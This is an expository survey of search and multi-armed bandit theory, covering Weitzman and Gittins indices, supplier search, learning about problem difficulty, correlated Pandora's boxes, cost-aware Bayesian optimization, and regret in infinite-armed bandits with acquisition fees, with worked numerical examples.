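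When each search brings one option and the supply never changes, the problem can be modeled without branching, as infinitely many untried arms, each with the search cost as a fee on its first pull. Banks and Sundaram (1992), in *Denumerable-Armed Bandits*, found the exact conditions under which Gittins's result extends to infinitely many arms. They also proved that any arm an optimal strategy selects has a positive chance of remaining an optimal choice forever, and applied this to job search.

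*Branching bandits* (Keller and Oldale, 2003) studies a search through projects with several stages, where the branching makes the payoffs of different actions correlated, and finds that a simple reservation price is still optimal.

### A buyer looking for suppliers

Fershtman and Pavan apply their theorem to a buyer, such as a town council that needs its waste collected. The buyer can keep using the firms it knows or spend a period looking for others. A good firm does satisfactory work some of the time, and a bad one never does. One success proves that a firm is good, and until then each failure makes that less likely.

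The search index determines how many failures she should put up with. Take suppliers like the slow-to-reveal option in the previous section, which is good with probability 0.4 and, if good, succeeds half the time. A success is worth 1 to the buyer, the discount factor is 0.9 and each search brings one new supplier. (In Fershtman and Pavan's version a search costs only the lost period. The other two rows add a fee.)

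| Fee for a search | Search index | Failures before she searches again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.293 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.198 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.115 | 4 |

In one model, the buyer doesn't know how many firms exist. Each search has the same probability of finding any given undiscovered firm, so she learns about the size of the market from her searches. The more searches she needed to find a given number of firms, the fewer she expects to be left and the lower the search index is.

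Whether finding more firms in a given number of searches makes her keener to search again depends on what she believed at the start. Suppose she believes that the number of firms follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of ten, and that a search finds each firm with probability one half. After one search, she expects that five firms remain to be found, whether she has found two or nine. If she had been nearly certain that there were ten firms, finding nine would leave her expecting about one more. If she had thought that the market was either tiny or huge, finding nine would suggest that it was huge and make her keener to search again.

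With a Poisson belief or a more concentrated one, the search index falls with every search, so the buyer becomes more patient with the firms she has. If two buyers have identical sets of firms with identical records, but one needed more searches to find them, a firm that joins the buyer who searched more expects more business and a higher profit, because she is less likely to find a replacement.

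The buyer's search goes wrong when firms know their own costs and she doesn't. A firm bids a price per job when it joins, and she adds a lump sum that makes it worthwhile to bid its true cost. If she gives more work to a firm with cost $c$, she has to leave more profit to every cheaper firm, which could otherwise pretend to have cost $c$. A buyer who cares only about her own surplus therefore treats the firm as if its cost were higher by

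$$\frac{G(c)}{g(c)},$$

where $G(c)$ is the share of firms with costs below $c$ and $g(c)$ is the density of costs there. This mark-up is zero for the cheapest firm and rises with cost. A buyer who counted the firms' profits as well as her own surplus would ignore it.

The mark-up lowers each firm's index by its full amount. It lowers the search index by an average of the mark-ups of the firms that a search might find, which lies between those of the cheapest and most expensive firms. Suppose that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that a firm with cost $c$ has a mark-up of $c$, and that the search index falls by 0.3. The index of a firm with a cost of 0.1 falls by only 0.1, so the buyer tolerates too many failures from it and searches too late. The index of a firm with a cost of 0.8 falls by 0.8, so she gives it too few chances and searches too early.

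Cheap suppliers therefore cause too little search and expensive ones too much. The cost that separates the two groups changes as the search goes on, but Fershtman and Pavan argue that it is usually close to the lowest possible cost both early and late. Early searches are likely to bring in cheap firms with small mark-ups, and later ones are likely to bring in hardly any firms. In both cases the search index falls only slightly, and most firms get too few chances.

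These predictions come from theory, and Fershtman and Pavan leave testing them to others. They could be tested with a buyer's records, by comparing how many failures she accepts from firms with different bids before she advertises again. Fershtman and Pavan mention a similar reversal in recruitment, where policies that help minority candidates in a fixed pool can hurt them when the recruiter builds the pool by searching.

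## When options share a common unknown

If a new hire fails, the employer may have picked the wrong person, or the job may be too hard for almost anyone. An employer who suspects the job is too hard will also expect less of the next applicant. Fershtman and Pavan's search index doesn't cover this case, because it can't depend on how earlier hires performed. The Gittins index has the same limitation. Brown and Smith (2013) explain in *Optimal Sequential Exploration* that independence between arms allows a decision maker to split a bandit problem into one manageable problem for each arm.

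Wu's problem-solver is in the employer's position. She pays $c$ for each new approach without knowing whether it is valid. She also doesn't know whether the problem is easy or hard, so when an approach fails, it may be invalid or the problem may be hard.

### One failure, two explanations

Suppose that each approach is valid with probability 0.5, independently of the others, and that the problem is easy with probability 0.5. A try with a valid approach succeeds with probability 0.8 if the problem is easy and 0.2 if it is hard. An invalid approach never succeeds.

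The first try succeeds with probability $0.25\times0.8+0.25\times0.2=0.25$. If it fails, these cases remain:

| | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Valid approach | 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 |
| Flawed approach | 0.25 | 0.25 |

They add up to 0.75. The chance that the approach is valid is now 0.25/0.75, or one third, and the chance that the problem is easy is 0.30/0.75, or 0.4. If she tries the same approach again, she succeeds with probability

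$$\frac{0.05\times0.8+0.20\times0.2}{0.75}=0.107.$$

A fresh approach succeeds with probability $0.5\,(0.4\times0.8+0.6\times0.2)=0.22$, down from 0.25, although she has learned nothing about that approach itself. If she then tries a second and a third approach once each and both fail, her beliefs change as follows.

| Failures so far | Chance that the problem is hard | Chance that the first approach is valid | Next try succeeds, old approach | Next try succeeds, fresh approach |
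|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| One, on the first approach | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.107 | 0.220 |
| One on each of two approaches | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.103 | 0.192 |
| One on each of three approaches | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.099 | 0.169 |

When a researcher's first approach to a problem has failed and other approaches also fail, she attributes more of the first failure to the problem itself. The first approach therefore becomes more likely to be valid, though its chance of succeeding on the next try still falls slightly. The chance that an untried approach will succeed falls much more, so its advantage over the approaches already tried shrinks.

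This is enough to make any index fail. Suppose that success is worth 1, a new approach costs 0.1, and she has one try left. After one failure, a new approach is worth $0.22-0.1=0.12$ and the old one 0.107, so she should pay for a new one. After one failure on each of two approaches, a new one is worth 0.092 and an old one 0.103, so she should retry an old one. An index would make the same choice both times, because it scores each approach only on its own record and cost, which are the same in both situations. The choice couldn't flip in this way if she knew how hard the problem was. On an easy problem, for example, a new approach would succeed with probability 0.4 and an approach with one failure with probability 0.133, however many others had failed.

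### When to pay for another approach

In Wu's full model time is continuous, and the problem-solver has one unit of effort at each moment, which she can split among her approaches. An approach is valid with probability $\nu_0$. Effort on a valid approach produces a breakthrough at rate $\lambda_E$ if the problem is easy and at the lower rate $\lambda_H$ if it is hard. The breakthrough is worth 1 and ends the problem. With a discount rate of $r$, a breakthrough at time $\tau$ after payments at times $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N$ leaves her with

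$$e^{-r\tau}-c\sum_{i=1}^N e^{-r\tau_i}.$$

Suppose first that she knows the breakthrough rate, $\lambda$. After effort $K$ without success, an approach is valid with probability

$$\nu(K)=\frac{\nu_0e^{-\lambda K}}{\nu_0e^{-\lambda K}+1-\nu_0}.$$

The approaches are then independent arms with an acquisition fee, and Gittins's theorem applies. An approach with effort $K$ behind it has the index $r\lambda\nu(K)/(r+\lambda\nu(K))$, which falls as she works. An untried approach has the index

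$$\max_K\;\frac{r\left[-c+\nu_0\frac{\lambda}{r+\lambda}\big(1-e^{-(r+\lambda)K}\big)\right]}{1-e^{-rK}\big(1-\nu_0+\nu_0e^{-\lambda K}\big)},$$

and Wu shows that the $K$ that maximises this expression, $K^*$, is also the effort at which an old approach's index has fallen to the same level. So she works on one approach up to $K^*$, pays for the next, and never goes back. She always has the option of another untried approach with the same index, and the old ones don't improve while she leaves them alone.

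A higher fee makes the problem-solver stay longer with each approach, and a higher breakthrough rate makes her move on sooner. If she is very patient, becoming a little less patient makes her move on sooner because a quick success matters more to her, but if she is very impatient, becoming more so makes her stay longer to put off the fee.

With unknown difficulty, two things change. She goes back to old approaches, and she demands more effort from them each time before she pays again. Wu first shows that she should always work on whichever approach has had the least effort, since it is the likeliest to be valid whether the problem is easy or hard. That leaves only the timing of the payments. With $n$ approaches in hand, she pays for another once each of them has had effort $K_n^*$, the smallest solution of

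$$(1-\delta_0)\,S_E(K)^n\,\phi_E(K)+\delta_0\,S_H(K)^n\,\phi_H(K)=0.$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the initial chance that the problem is hard, and $S_E(K)$ and $S_H(K)$ are the chances that an approach has not succeeded after effort $K$ on an easy or a hard problem. The terms $\phi_E$ and $\phi_H$ measure her gain from slightly delaying the next payment if she knew the difficulty. Each is zero at the $K^*$ for that difficulty. $K^*$ is larger for a hard problem, so between the two values she would gain from waiting if the problem were hard and lose if it were easy. Failure is more common on hard problems, so as $n$ grows, the hard case gets more weight and the threshold rises.

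In one of Wu's examples, $\nu_0$ is 0.75, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, the breakthrough rates are 2 and 1, the discount rate is 1 and the fee is 0.1. If the decision maker knew the difficulty, she would give each approach 0.79 units of effort on an easy problem, or 1.53 on a hard one, before paying for another. Without that knowledge, she works on the first approach until time 1.06 and then pays for a second. She works on the second alone until time 2.12, when it has had as much effort as the first. She then divides her time between the two until time 2.25, when each has had about 1.13 units, and pays for a third. She pays for a fourth at about time 3.63, when each of the three has had about 1.21 units.

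As long as a hard problem isn't impossible, she never stops paying for new approaches, even if she would have refused to start on a problem she knew to be hard. If she keeps failing with the same approaches, she eventually concludes that they are all flawed, and failing with a flawed approach gives her no information about the difficulty of the problem. Her belief about the problem therefore drifts back towards its starting point, where she was willing to pay. In the example with separate tries, the chance that the problem is hard is 0.60 after one failure with a single approach and 0.61 after two, but only 0.53 after ten. If hard problems are impossible ($\lambda_H=0$), failure only makes her more pessimistic about the problem, and she stops paying after a finite number of approaches.

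Going back to an old approach doesn't prove that someone is learning about difficulty. Wu notes that a problem-solver who knows the difficulty may also go back if her approaches differ and she tried the best ones first. Wu also cites Carnehl and Schneider (2023), where a deadline has the same effect.

### Why a funded entrepreneur tries too few approaches

Wu also considers an entrepreneur who needs an investor's support. The investor can see whether she succeeds but not which approaches she is working on, and can pay her only with a share of the prize. She wants a breakthrough as early as possible, so she has no reason to shirk. But she bears the whole cost of thinking up each new approach and keeps only part of any prize it brings, so she stays with the old ones too long.

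To study this, Wu lets the number of approaches grow continuously, with each one cheap and unlikely to be valid. If the entrepreneur knows the difficulty and has a fixed share $\alpha$, the effort $d$ that she puts into each approach solves

$$\alpha\,r\,\nu_0\big(1-e^{-\lambda d}-\lambda d\,e^{-\lambda d}\big)=c\,\big(r+\nu_0\lambda e^{-\lambda d}\big).$$

In an example from Wu with $\nu_0=0.85$, $c=0.5$ and both $\lambda$ and $r$ equal to 1, an entrepreneur who kept the whole prize would put about 2.2 units of effort into each approach. The best fixed share for the investor to offer is about 66 per cent, which leads the entrepreneur to put about 4 units into each approach. She therefore adds new approaches little more than half as fast as she should. A larger share would make her search more widely but leave the investor with less of the prize.

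The investor can do better by varying the agent's share over time. When the difficulty is known, the best share starts high and falls towards $c/\nu_0$, the lowest share at which the agent would look for new approaches at all. An approach added early raises the chance of success at every later date, so the investor rewards early success most. In standard models of hidden effort, today's work affects only today's output, and the best contracts reward later success more.

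Learning about difficulty can also lead the investor to raise the entrepreneur's share. A run of failures makes both of them more pessimistic, so she may need a larger share to keep looking. In one of Wu's examples, the share falls, rises for a while, and then falls again. These results cover only contracts under which the entrepreneur keeps adding approaches gradually, so they don't show whether the investor would do better with a deadline.

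### A common unknown that one stage resolves

The simple reservation-price rule can still be optimal when options are dependent, as it is for Keller and Oldale's branching projects. An earlier version of their paper, *Exploring a Branching Structure* (1994), uses research and development as its example.

Suppose a preliminary study costs 4 and shows whether a family of materials is good, which has a one-in-two chance of being true. If the family is good, the firm can test two variants at a cost of 10 each, and each has an independent one-in-two chance of being worth 100. The two payoffs are correlated, because both are zero if the family is bad. But the firm can test a variant only after learning that the family is good, so a failed test of one variant doesn't change the other's chance of success.

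The correlation therefore comes entirely from a shared stage, which the firm finishes before the projects separate. At any moment, the result of one available arm gives no information about the others, which is all an index requires. Each variant has a reservation value of 80. The study leads to at least one success with probability 0.375, so its reservation value $z$ solves $0.375\,(80-z)=4$, which gives about 69. The firm should start the study if it has less than that in hand.

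If the firm skipped the study and tested a variant at once, a failure would lower the chance that the family is good from one half to one third, making the other variant look worse. Wu's problem-solver is in this situation because she can't buy a study that reveals the difficulty and learns about it only by trying approaches. Wu points out that Keller and Oldale's condition doesn't hold in this case.

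### Boxes with related prizes

Pandora's boxes may also be related without sharing a single common cause. The literature usually states this problem in terms of costs. A shopper pays to see each price and wants to minimize the average total of her search costs and the price she finally pays. *Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues, 2019) gave the first guarantees for this problem.

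The best policy can now change its search order after each price, which can save many visits. Suppose that one of 100 shops, equally likely to be any of them, gives the article away, the other 99 don't have it, and each visit costs 1. Another shop sells the article at an absurdly high price whose last digits are the number of the shop giving it away. A shopper who knows what the digits mean needs two visits, compared with an average of 50.5 for one who doesn't.

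Chawla and colleagues use a construction of this kind to show that a shopper can't learn from past prices how to match the best policy. The prices in the first few boxes could encode the location of the good box in any way, so she would have to see nearly every combination to learn the code. They therefore compare her with someone who has to fix the order in advance but can stop at any time. In Weitzman's model this restriction doesn't worsen the result, because his rule fixes the order anyway.

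Guarantees against that benchmark have improved quickly. Chawla and colleagues could keep the shopper's total cost within 9.22 times the best possible. *Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem* reports that Gergatsouli and Tzamos (2023) lowered this factor to 4.43 by extending Weitzman's rule to related boxes, and it presents an algorithm that lowers it to 4. The new algorithm opens the boxes in a partly random order and stops, roughly, once the shopper has spent half as much on looking as the lowest price she has found.

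No efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor below 4 unless P = NP. This holds even when every box is either free or useless and each costs 1 to open. The shopper then only has to choose an order that finds a free box quickly on average, and computer scientists have known since 2004 that 4 is the limit for that problem. The guarantee does not cover the gap between a fixed order and a flexible one, which is a factor of 25 in the example with 100 shops.

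The shopper may know all the possible combinations of prices and their odds, and want to compete with the fully flexible policy. *Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is essentially as hard as the well-known problem of identifying which of $m$ equally likely hypotheses is true with as few tests as possible on average. Opening a box, like running a test, can be worthwhile for what it reveals about the rest. For $m$ combinations of prices, a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a total cost within a factor of roughly $\log m$ of the optimum. Nobody knows whether one can guarantee a fixed factor.

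They also study a case closer to Wu's, in which the boxes are independent once the shopper knows which of $m$ states of the world she is in. If she knew the state, she could follow Weitzman's rule. Their algorithm comes within a fixed factor of the optimum if, for each box, any two states give either identical odds or clearly different ones. Its running time is a power of the number of boxes, but the exponent grows with the square of the number of states, so it is practical at most for very few states.

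All of this applies to a shopper who wants low costs. For Pandora, who wants the largest prize net of fees, Chawla and colleagues proved in 2019 that no efficient policy can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum, even when compared only with policies that always open the same set of boxes. The two ways of stating the problem are equivalent when the boxes are independent and an exact solution exists, but they differ for approximations because a net prize is a difference. If the best policy wins 100 and pays 99 in fees, a policy that wins the same prize but pays 2 per cent more in fees makes a loss.

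### Weitzman's index as a rule of thumb

In practice, people often use the index on related options anyway. A common case is tuning a machine-learning model, where each combination of settings takes hours of computing to test and similar combinations tend to give similar results. *Bayesian optimization* handles such problems with a statistical model of how the results depend on the settings, and each test updates the model's predictions for untested combinations. Scully and Terenin point out that if each test has a price and the user can stop at any time, this is exactly Pandora's problem with correlated boxes.

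Xie, Astudillo and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index*, propose the most direct adaptation of Weitzman's rule. After each test, the user updates the model and then computes a reservation value $g$ for every untested point $x$ from

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(f(x)-g,\,0)\big]=\lambda\,c(x),$$

where the average uses the current predictions for $f(x)$, $c(x)$ is the cost of the test, and $\lambda$ converts costs into the units of $f$. She tests the point with the highest value. She therefore uses the correlations when she learns from a result, but ignores them when she decides what to test next, so she gives a point no credit for what it would teach her about its neighbours.

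The usual alternative divides the expected improvement over the best result so far by the cost of the test. That rule looks only one step ahead, and it can do arbitrarily badly because it spends too much on cheap points that have little potential. It also picks the same points whether every test costs a fraction of a cent or a million dollars. Xie and colleagues expected their index to do best when the function has many inputs, since most points are then far apart and nearly independent.

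They tested this on random functions with 8, 16 and 32 inputs, on three standard artificial functions with 16 inputs, and on three applied benchmarks. They repeated most experiments 16 times. One version of the index kept $\lambda$ fixed at 0.0001, and another started $\lambda$ at 0.1 and halved it whenever Weitzman's rule would have stopped. On the random functions with 8 inputs, the index matched or beat a more elaborate method that plans several tests ahead. With 16 inputs it clearly beat that method, though the strongest simple rules often came close to the index. With 32 inputs and equal costs, no method did better than choosing points at random.

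The applied results were mixed. The index matched or beat its rivals on a pest-control problem with 25 inputs and a lunar-landing problem with 12. On a robot-pushing problem with 14 inputs, the version with a fixed $\lambda$ did poorly, and rules based on expected improvement did best. It had also been outperformed on one artificial function with few local peaks, so Xie and colleagues suspect that the index explores too much when the function is simpler than the model assumes.

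The later paper *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025) adds the other half of Weitzman's rule, the decision to stop. Its rule is to stop when the best result so far is at least as good as every remaining reservation value, which is the same as stopping when no single test has an expected improvement greater than its cost. Until then, each test the user runs is worth its cost on average, so she can't do worse on average than if she had stopped after the first one. This guarantee is weak, but no stronger one is possible when tests are very expensive, because stopping at once is then the best choice.

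Their experiments used 50 repetitions. One benchmark covers 35 datasets, with 2,000 combinations of settings to choose from on each. They scored seven stopping rules by the final error plus the cost of computing, using three exchange rates between computing time and accuracy. The lowest rate treats 1,000 seconds as worth one percentage point of accuracy. When they also used the index to choose the points, their rule came in the top three on 21 to 26 datasets, depending on the exchange rate, and first on 7 to 10. A rule ranked at random would come in the top three on 15 datasets on average. With expected improvement per unit cost choosing the points, the same stopping rule did slightly better and came first on 13 or 14.

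On a second benchmark, with 32,768 neural-network designs, cruder rules did better on two of three datasets. One of these rules stops when the best result hasn't changed for five tests. *The Staged Pandora's Box* (2026) extends reservation values to tests that the user can run at several levels of accuracy.

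## How many options to buy when the supply is unlimited

Most of the policies so far maximise an average based on probabilities the decision maker trusts. Researchers who study learning algorithms usually try instead to limit regret, the shortfall against a benchmark. If options cost money, the benchmark can be someone who gets them free or who also has to buy them, and this choice can reverse the advice.

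### Choosing the benchmark

Suppose a decision maker has 100 periods left and a known option that pays 0.5 per period. For a fee of 20, she can buy a new option that pays either 0.8 in every period or nothing, and she has no idea how likely each outcome is. If it pays nothing, she goes back to the known option after one period.

| Total earnings | New option pays 0.8 | New option pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
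| She buys | 60 | 29.5 |
| She refuses | 50 | 50 |
| Benchmark: knows the best option, pays no fee | 80 | 50 |
| Benchmark: knows the best option, pays the fee to use it | 60 | 50 |

If she wants to limit her worst regret, she should buy when regret is measured against the free benchmark, because she can lose 20.5 by buying and 30 by refusing. She should refuse when it is measured against the paying benchmark, because she can then lose only 10 by refusing but still 20.5 by buying.

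Regret against the free benchmark also includes losses that nobody could have avoided. If she knew that the new option paid 0.6, she would be right to refuse it in any run shorter than 200 periods, but her regret would still grow by 0.1 each period, as if she were failing to learn.

Auster and Che's benchmark is an oracle who knows where the prizes are but still pays to open a box. Work on observation charges often uses a benchmark that pays nothing. For example, *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024) adds the charges to the learner's losses but not to those of the comparison arm. For a single known problem, the choice of benchmark doesn't affect which policy is best, because it shifts every policy's regret by the same amount. The figures below use the benchmark that pays nothing.

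### Ten options or an endless supply

If only $K$ options are available, a fee of $c$ on each adds at most $cK$ to regret, however long the player continues. Without fees, the smallest possible worst-case regret over $T$ periods grows like $\sqrt{KT}$, a classical result restated in *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026). With ten options at 4 each, the fees come to at most 40. Leaving out a constant factor, $\sqrt{KT}$ is 316 after 10,000 periods and 3,162 after a million, so the fees soon become small by comparison.

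They don't fade in this way if she can always buy another option. Suppose each purchase draws an option at random from an unlimited supply, which the literature calls a *reservoir*. Each option pays a fixed amount per period, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and she learns this amount by using the option once. The benchmark earns 1 per period.

She buys until she finds an option that pays at least $1-e$, and keeps that one. A fraction $e$ of all options are good enough, so she expects to buy $1/e$ of them. Each costs her the fee and about 0.5 in reward, since an average option pays 0.5 less than the best one while she tries it. The option she keeps falls short by $e/2$ on average for the remaining periods, which are nearly all of them. Her regret is therefore about

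$$\frac{c+0.5}{e}+\frac{Te}{2}.$$

Being choosier raises the first term and lowers the second. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at $e=\sqrt{(2c+1)/T}$. Her regret is then $\sqrt{(2c+1)\,T}$.

With $T=10{,}000$ and no fee, she should hold out for an option within 0.01 of the top. She buys about 100 options and has a regret of 100, half from trying poor options and half from settling for a slightly imperfect one. With a fee of 4, she should accept any option within 0.03 of the top. She buys about 33 options and has a regret of 300, with 133 from fees, 17 from trying poor options and 150 from settling for an imperfect one. If she ignored the fee and held out for an option within 0.01, her regret would be 500.

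Over a million periods, she would buy 1,000 options without the fee, with a regret of 1,000, and 333 options with the fee, with a regret of 3,000. The fee triples her regret at every horizon.

These numbers hold only if there is always a slightly better option to find. Suppose instead that one option in 20 pays 1 and all the others pay 0.5. She would buy 20 options on average and lose about 90, whether she had 10,000 periods or a million. With noisy rewards, regret in this kind of problem grows with the number of periods, but slowly. Kalvit and Zeevi (2020), in *From Finite to Countable-Armed Bandits*, achieve regret of order $\log T$ when the reservoir contains a finite number of types and the player knows how many there are.

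A large fixed set of options behaves much like an unlimited supply. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020) study $K$ options whose average rewards come from a distribution like the uniform one. They find that when $K$ exceeds about $\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of periods, the player should pick about $\sqrt T$ options at random and ignore the rest, because trying each option even once loses too much reward. A fee for each option strengthens the case for ignoring most of them. If there are 1,000 options at 4 each and 10,000 periods, buying them all would cost 4,000, while stopping at the first one within 0.03 of the top keeps the player's total regret near 300, fees included.

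### Weitzman's equation again

Chan and Hu (2018), in *Infinite Arms Bandit*, solve a more general version of this calculation. Let $\mu$ be the amount by which a new option's average reward falls short of the best possible, and let $\lambda$ be the expected cost of trying it. If she learns $\mu$ from the trial, the largest shortfall $\zeta$ that she should accept solves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\zeta-\mu,\,0)\big]=\frac{\lambda}{T},$$

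and her regret is $T\zeta$. For uniform pay the left side is $\zeta^2/2$, so putting in $\lambda=c+0.5$ gives $\sqrt{(2c+1)T}$ once more.

Multiplying this equation by $T$ gives Weitzman's equation for the reservation value. Each option is a box that costs $c+0.5$ to open, and the prize inside is the option's pay over $T$ periods. With a fee of 4 and 10,000 periods, the reservation value is $10{,}000-300=9{,}700$, which is the value to the searcher of an unlimited supply of such boxes.

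The shortfall she should accept, 0.03, equals her regret per period, $300/10{,}000$. So she should keep an option if it loses no more per period than her expected average loss per period over the whole run, including purchases.

Chan and Hu's own $\lambda$ is the reward that a player loses in finding out that an option isn't good enough, and it includes no fee. Other work on unlimited reservoirs also leaves out a one-off fee, or charges for something else. In Li and Xia's *Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits with Budget Constraints*, for example, the player pays for every pull from a fixed budget.

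### When the only price is a pull

Berry, Chen and colleagues gave the study of unlimited reservoirs its present form in *Bandit Problems With Infinitely Many Arms* (1997). They state that they don't consider sampling costs. In their model, each pull either succeeds or fails, and an option's success rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The best possible option always succeeds, so the player's regret is her number of failures.

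One pull no longer reveals an option's quality. The simplest policy is to keep each option until it fails once, then replace it permanently with a new one. An option succeeds at least $s$ times before its first failure with probability $1/(s+1)$. Adding these probabilities up to $s = T$ gives an average of about $\ln T$ successes per option, and hence about $T/\ln T$ failures in $T$ pulls, or roughly 1,090 in 10,000 pulls. The policy wastes good options, since a player would drop one after a single failure even if it had succeeded 500 times in a row. Berry and colleagues remark that a firm following this policy would dismiss many employees after one mistake.

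Allowing each option a fixed failure rate doesn't solve the problem. If she keeps any option that fails at most 5 per cent of the time, she may settle on one that fails 4 per cent of the time and use it forever. Her failures then grow in proportion to $T$, which is worse than $T/\ln T$ in the long run.

Berry and colleagues therefore make the standard depend on the horizon $T$. The player drops each option at its first failure until one succeeds $\sqrt T$ times in a row, then keeps that one for all the remaining pulls. The probability of such a run is about $1/\sqrt T$ for each option, so she tries about $\sqrt T$ options, at one failure each. After $\sqrt T$ successes in a row, an option fails about once in $\sqrt T$ pulls, which adds about another $\sqrt T$ failures by the end. The total is about $2\sqrt T$, or 200 failures in 10,000 pulls.

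Two other versions let her go back to an earlier option. In one, she tries at most $\sqrt T$ options and, if none has produced the run, returns to the one with the best record. In the other, for the first $\sqrt T\ln T$ pulls (about 920 out of 10,000), she drops each option at its first failure, and then she uses the one with the best record. Berry and colleagues give a limit of $2\sqrt T$ for these too, but Chan and Hu's simulations had 260 and 311 failures in 10,000 pulls, against 193 for the version without going back. This is probably because the argument for the limit relies on the option with the best record being truly the best, which it often isn't.

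Berry and colleagues also argued that every policy has at least about $\sqrt{2T}$ failures, 141 in this example, but their argument had a gap. They incorrectly suspected that the true minimum was $2\sqrt T$.

### Two targets instead of one

Bonald and Proutière (2013), in *Two-Target Algorithms for Infinite-Armed Bandits with Bernoulli Rewards*, found that the proof of the lower bound assumes that the number of options a player tries is unrelated to how good they are. But if she drops each option at its first failure and is still using her first one after 10,000 pulls, that option must be exceptional. The bound of $\sqrt{2T}$ is still correct for uniform success rates, but the general version of the theorem is false. For one non-uniform reservoir, it gives a minimum of about $2.31\sqrt T$, while Bonald and Proutière have a policy that gets arbitrarily close to $2\sqrt T$.

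Their corrected proof uses an oracle that reveals an option's success rate as soon as the option fails once. Suppose the best option the player knows fails at a rate $x$. She needs to try $1/x$ new options on average to find a better one, and each fails once before she learns its rate. The better one would lower her failure rate by $x/2$ on average, which saves at most $Tx/2$ failures, so trying more options is worthwhile only if $x$ is above $\sqrt{2/T}$. This is the same calculation as for noise-free options, with a price of one failure per option. She has about $\sqrt{2T}$ failures even with the oracle's help, so she can't have fewer without it.

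Their policy comes close to this without an oracle, by testing each option twice. For 10,000 pulls and three allowed failures, it works as follows:

1. Use a new option until its first failure. If it has had fewer than 17 successes, drop it.
2. Otherwise continue until its third failure. If it has had fewer than 212 successes in total, drop it.
3. Otherwise keep it for all the remaining pulls.

The first target, the cube root of $T/2$, eliminates bad options quickly. The second, $m\sqrt{T/2}$, where $m$ is the number of failures allowed, picks out a good one. With large $m$ and a long horizon, the player tries about 71 options and settles on one that fails 0.7 per cent of the time. A player who waits for a single run of 100 successes tries about 100 options and settles on one that fails 1 per cent of the time. The single run is a cruder test because an option that fails 2 per cent of the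 time still passes it about one time in eight.

Bonald and Proutière also treat a player who doesn't know in advance how many pulls she will make. Her targets rise with the number of pulls so far, so she may later drop an option she had accepted. Her regret then approaches $2\sqrt T$, and they conjecture that no strategy can do better. If so, not knowing the horizon leads to about 40 per cent more failures.

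### Checking after every failure

Chan and Hu's policy tests an option at each failure instead of only at the first and the $m$th. It compares the option's average loss so far with a target $\zeta$, which is $\sqrt{2/T}$ for uniform success rates, or 1.4 per cent for 10,000 pulls. She drops the option and takes a new one if either of two things happens:

- Its failure rate so far is more than $\ln\ln T$ times the target. Here that is 2.2 times, or 3.1 per cent, so an option that fails before its 32nd pull goes at once.
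- Its failure rate so far is above the target by more than $\ln\ln T$ standard errors. This catches options that are only slightly too poor, once there is enough evidence against them.

Chan and Hu prove that this policy's regret approaches the lower bound as $T$ grows. Their result covers many kinds of reward that have an upper limit, not only successes and failures, and the player doesn't need to know how an option's rewards vary around their average. They simulated the policies 10,000 times for each horizon, with uniformly distributed success rates.

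| Average number of failures | $T=1{,}000$ | $T=10{,}000$ | $T=100{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop at the first failure | 152 | 1,123 | 8,955 |
| Keep after a run of $\sqrt T$ | 58 | 193 | 618 |
| Two targets, three failures allowed | 53 | 167 | 534 |
| Two targets, six failures allowed | 56 | 165 | 511 |
| Check after every failure | 52 | 162 | 504 |
| Lower bound, $\sqrt{2T}$ | 45 | 141 | 447 |

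Chan and Hu don't include an acquisition fee, but one would fit easily into this scheme. Each new option would cost the fee $c$ plus one failure, so $\lambda$ would be $c+1$ and the lowest possible regret would be about $\sqrt{2(c+1)T}$. With a fee of 4 and 10,000 pulls, the lowest regret is about 316, compared with 300 when one use reveals an option's pay. Without a fee, the figures are 141 and 100. Noise therefore matters much less when options are expensive, because the fee is then most of a new option's cost.

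### When good options are rarer

Few reservoirs are uniform. *Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Audibert and Munos, 2008) describes a reservoir by a single number, $\beta$, such that the chance that a new option is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average reward is proportional to $\varepsilon^\beta$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. For the uniform reservoir $\beta$ is 1. If $\beta$ is 2, halving $\varepsilon$ makes such an option four times as rare. This model of the reservoir is still the usual assumption, for instance in *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Infinite-Armed Bandits* (2025), where the options' rewards also change over time.

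Chan and Hu's equation gives the number of purchases for any $\beta$. The table is calculated for 10,000 periods, assuming that each option's reward is between 0 and 1, that one use reveals it, and that it has a probability of exactly $\varepsilon^\beta$ of being within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum.

| $\beta$ | Chance of being within 0.1 of the top | Purchases and regret, no fee | Purchases and regret, fee of 4 |
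|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 27 and 14 | 12 and 75 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 100 and 100 | 33 and 300 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 292 and 585 | 80 and 1,119 |

The fee increases regret by the largest amount when good options are rare, but by the largest proportion when they are common, because a player could then find an excellent option with little regret if there were no fee.

In general, the number of purchases and the regret both grow in proportion to $T^{\beta/(1+\beta)}$, which is $\sqrt T$ for the uniform reservoir and $T^{2/3}$ when $\beta$ is 2. Wang and colleagues prove that no policy can make regret grow more slowly, with or without noise. Slower growth would require spending most pulls on an option whose shortfall is below about $T^{-1/(1+\beta)}$. Finding one takes about $T^{\beta/(1+\beta)}$ attempts, most of which lose a fixed amount of reward on the first pull.

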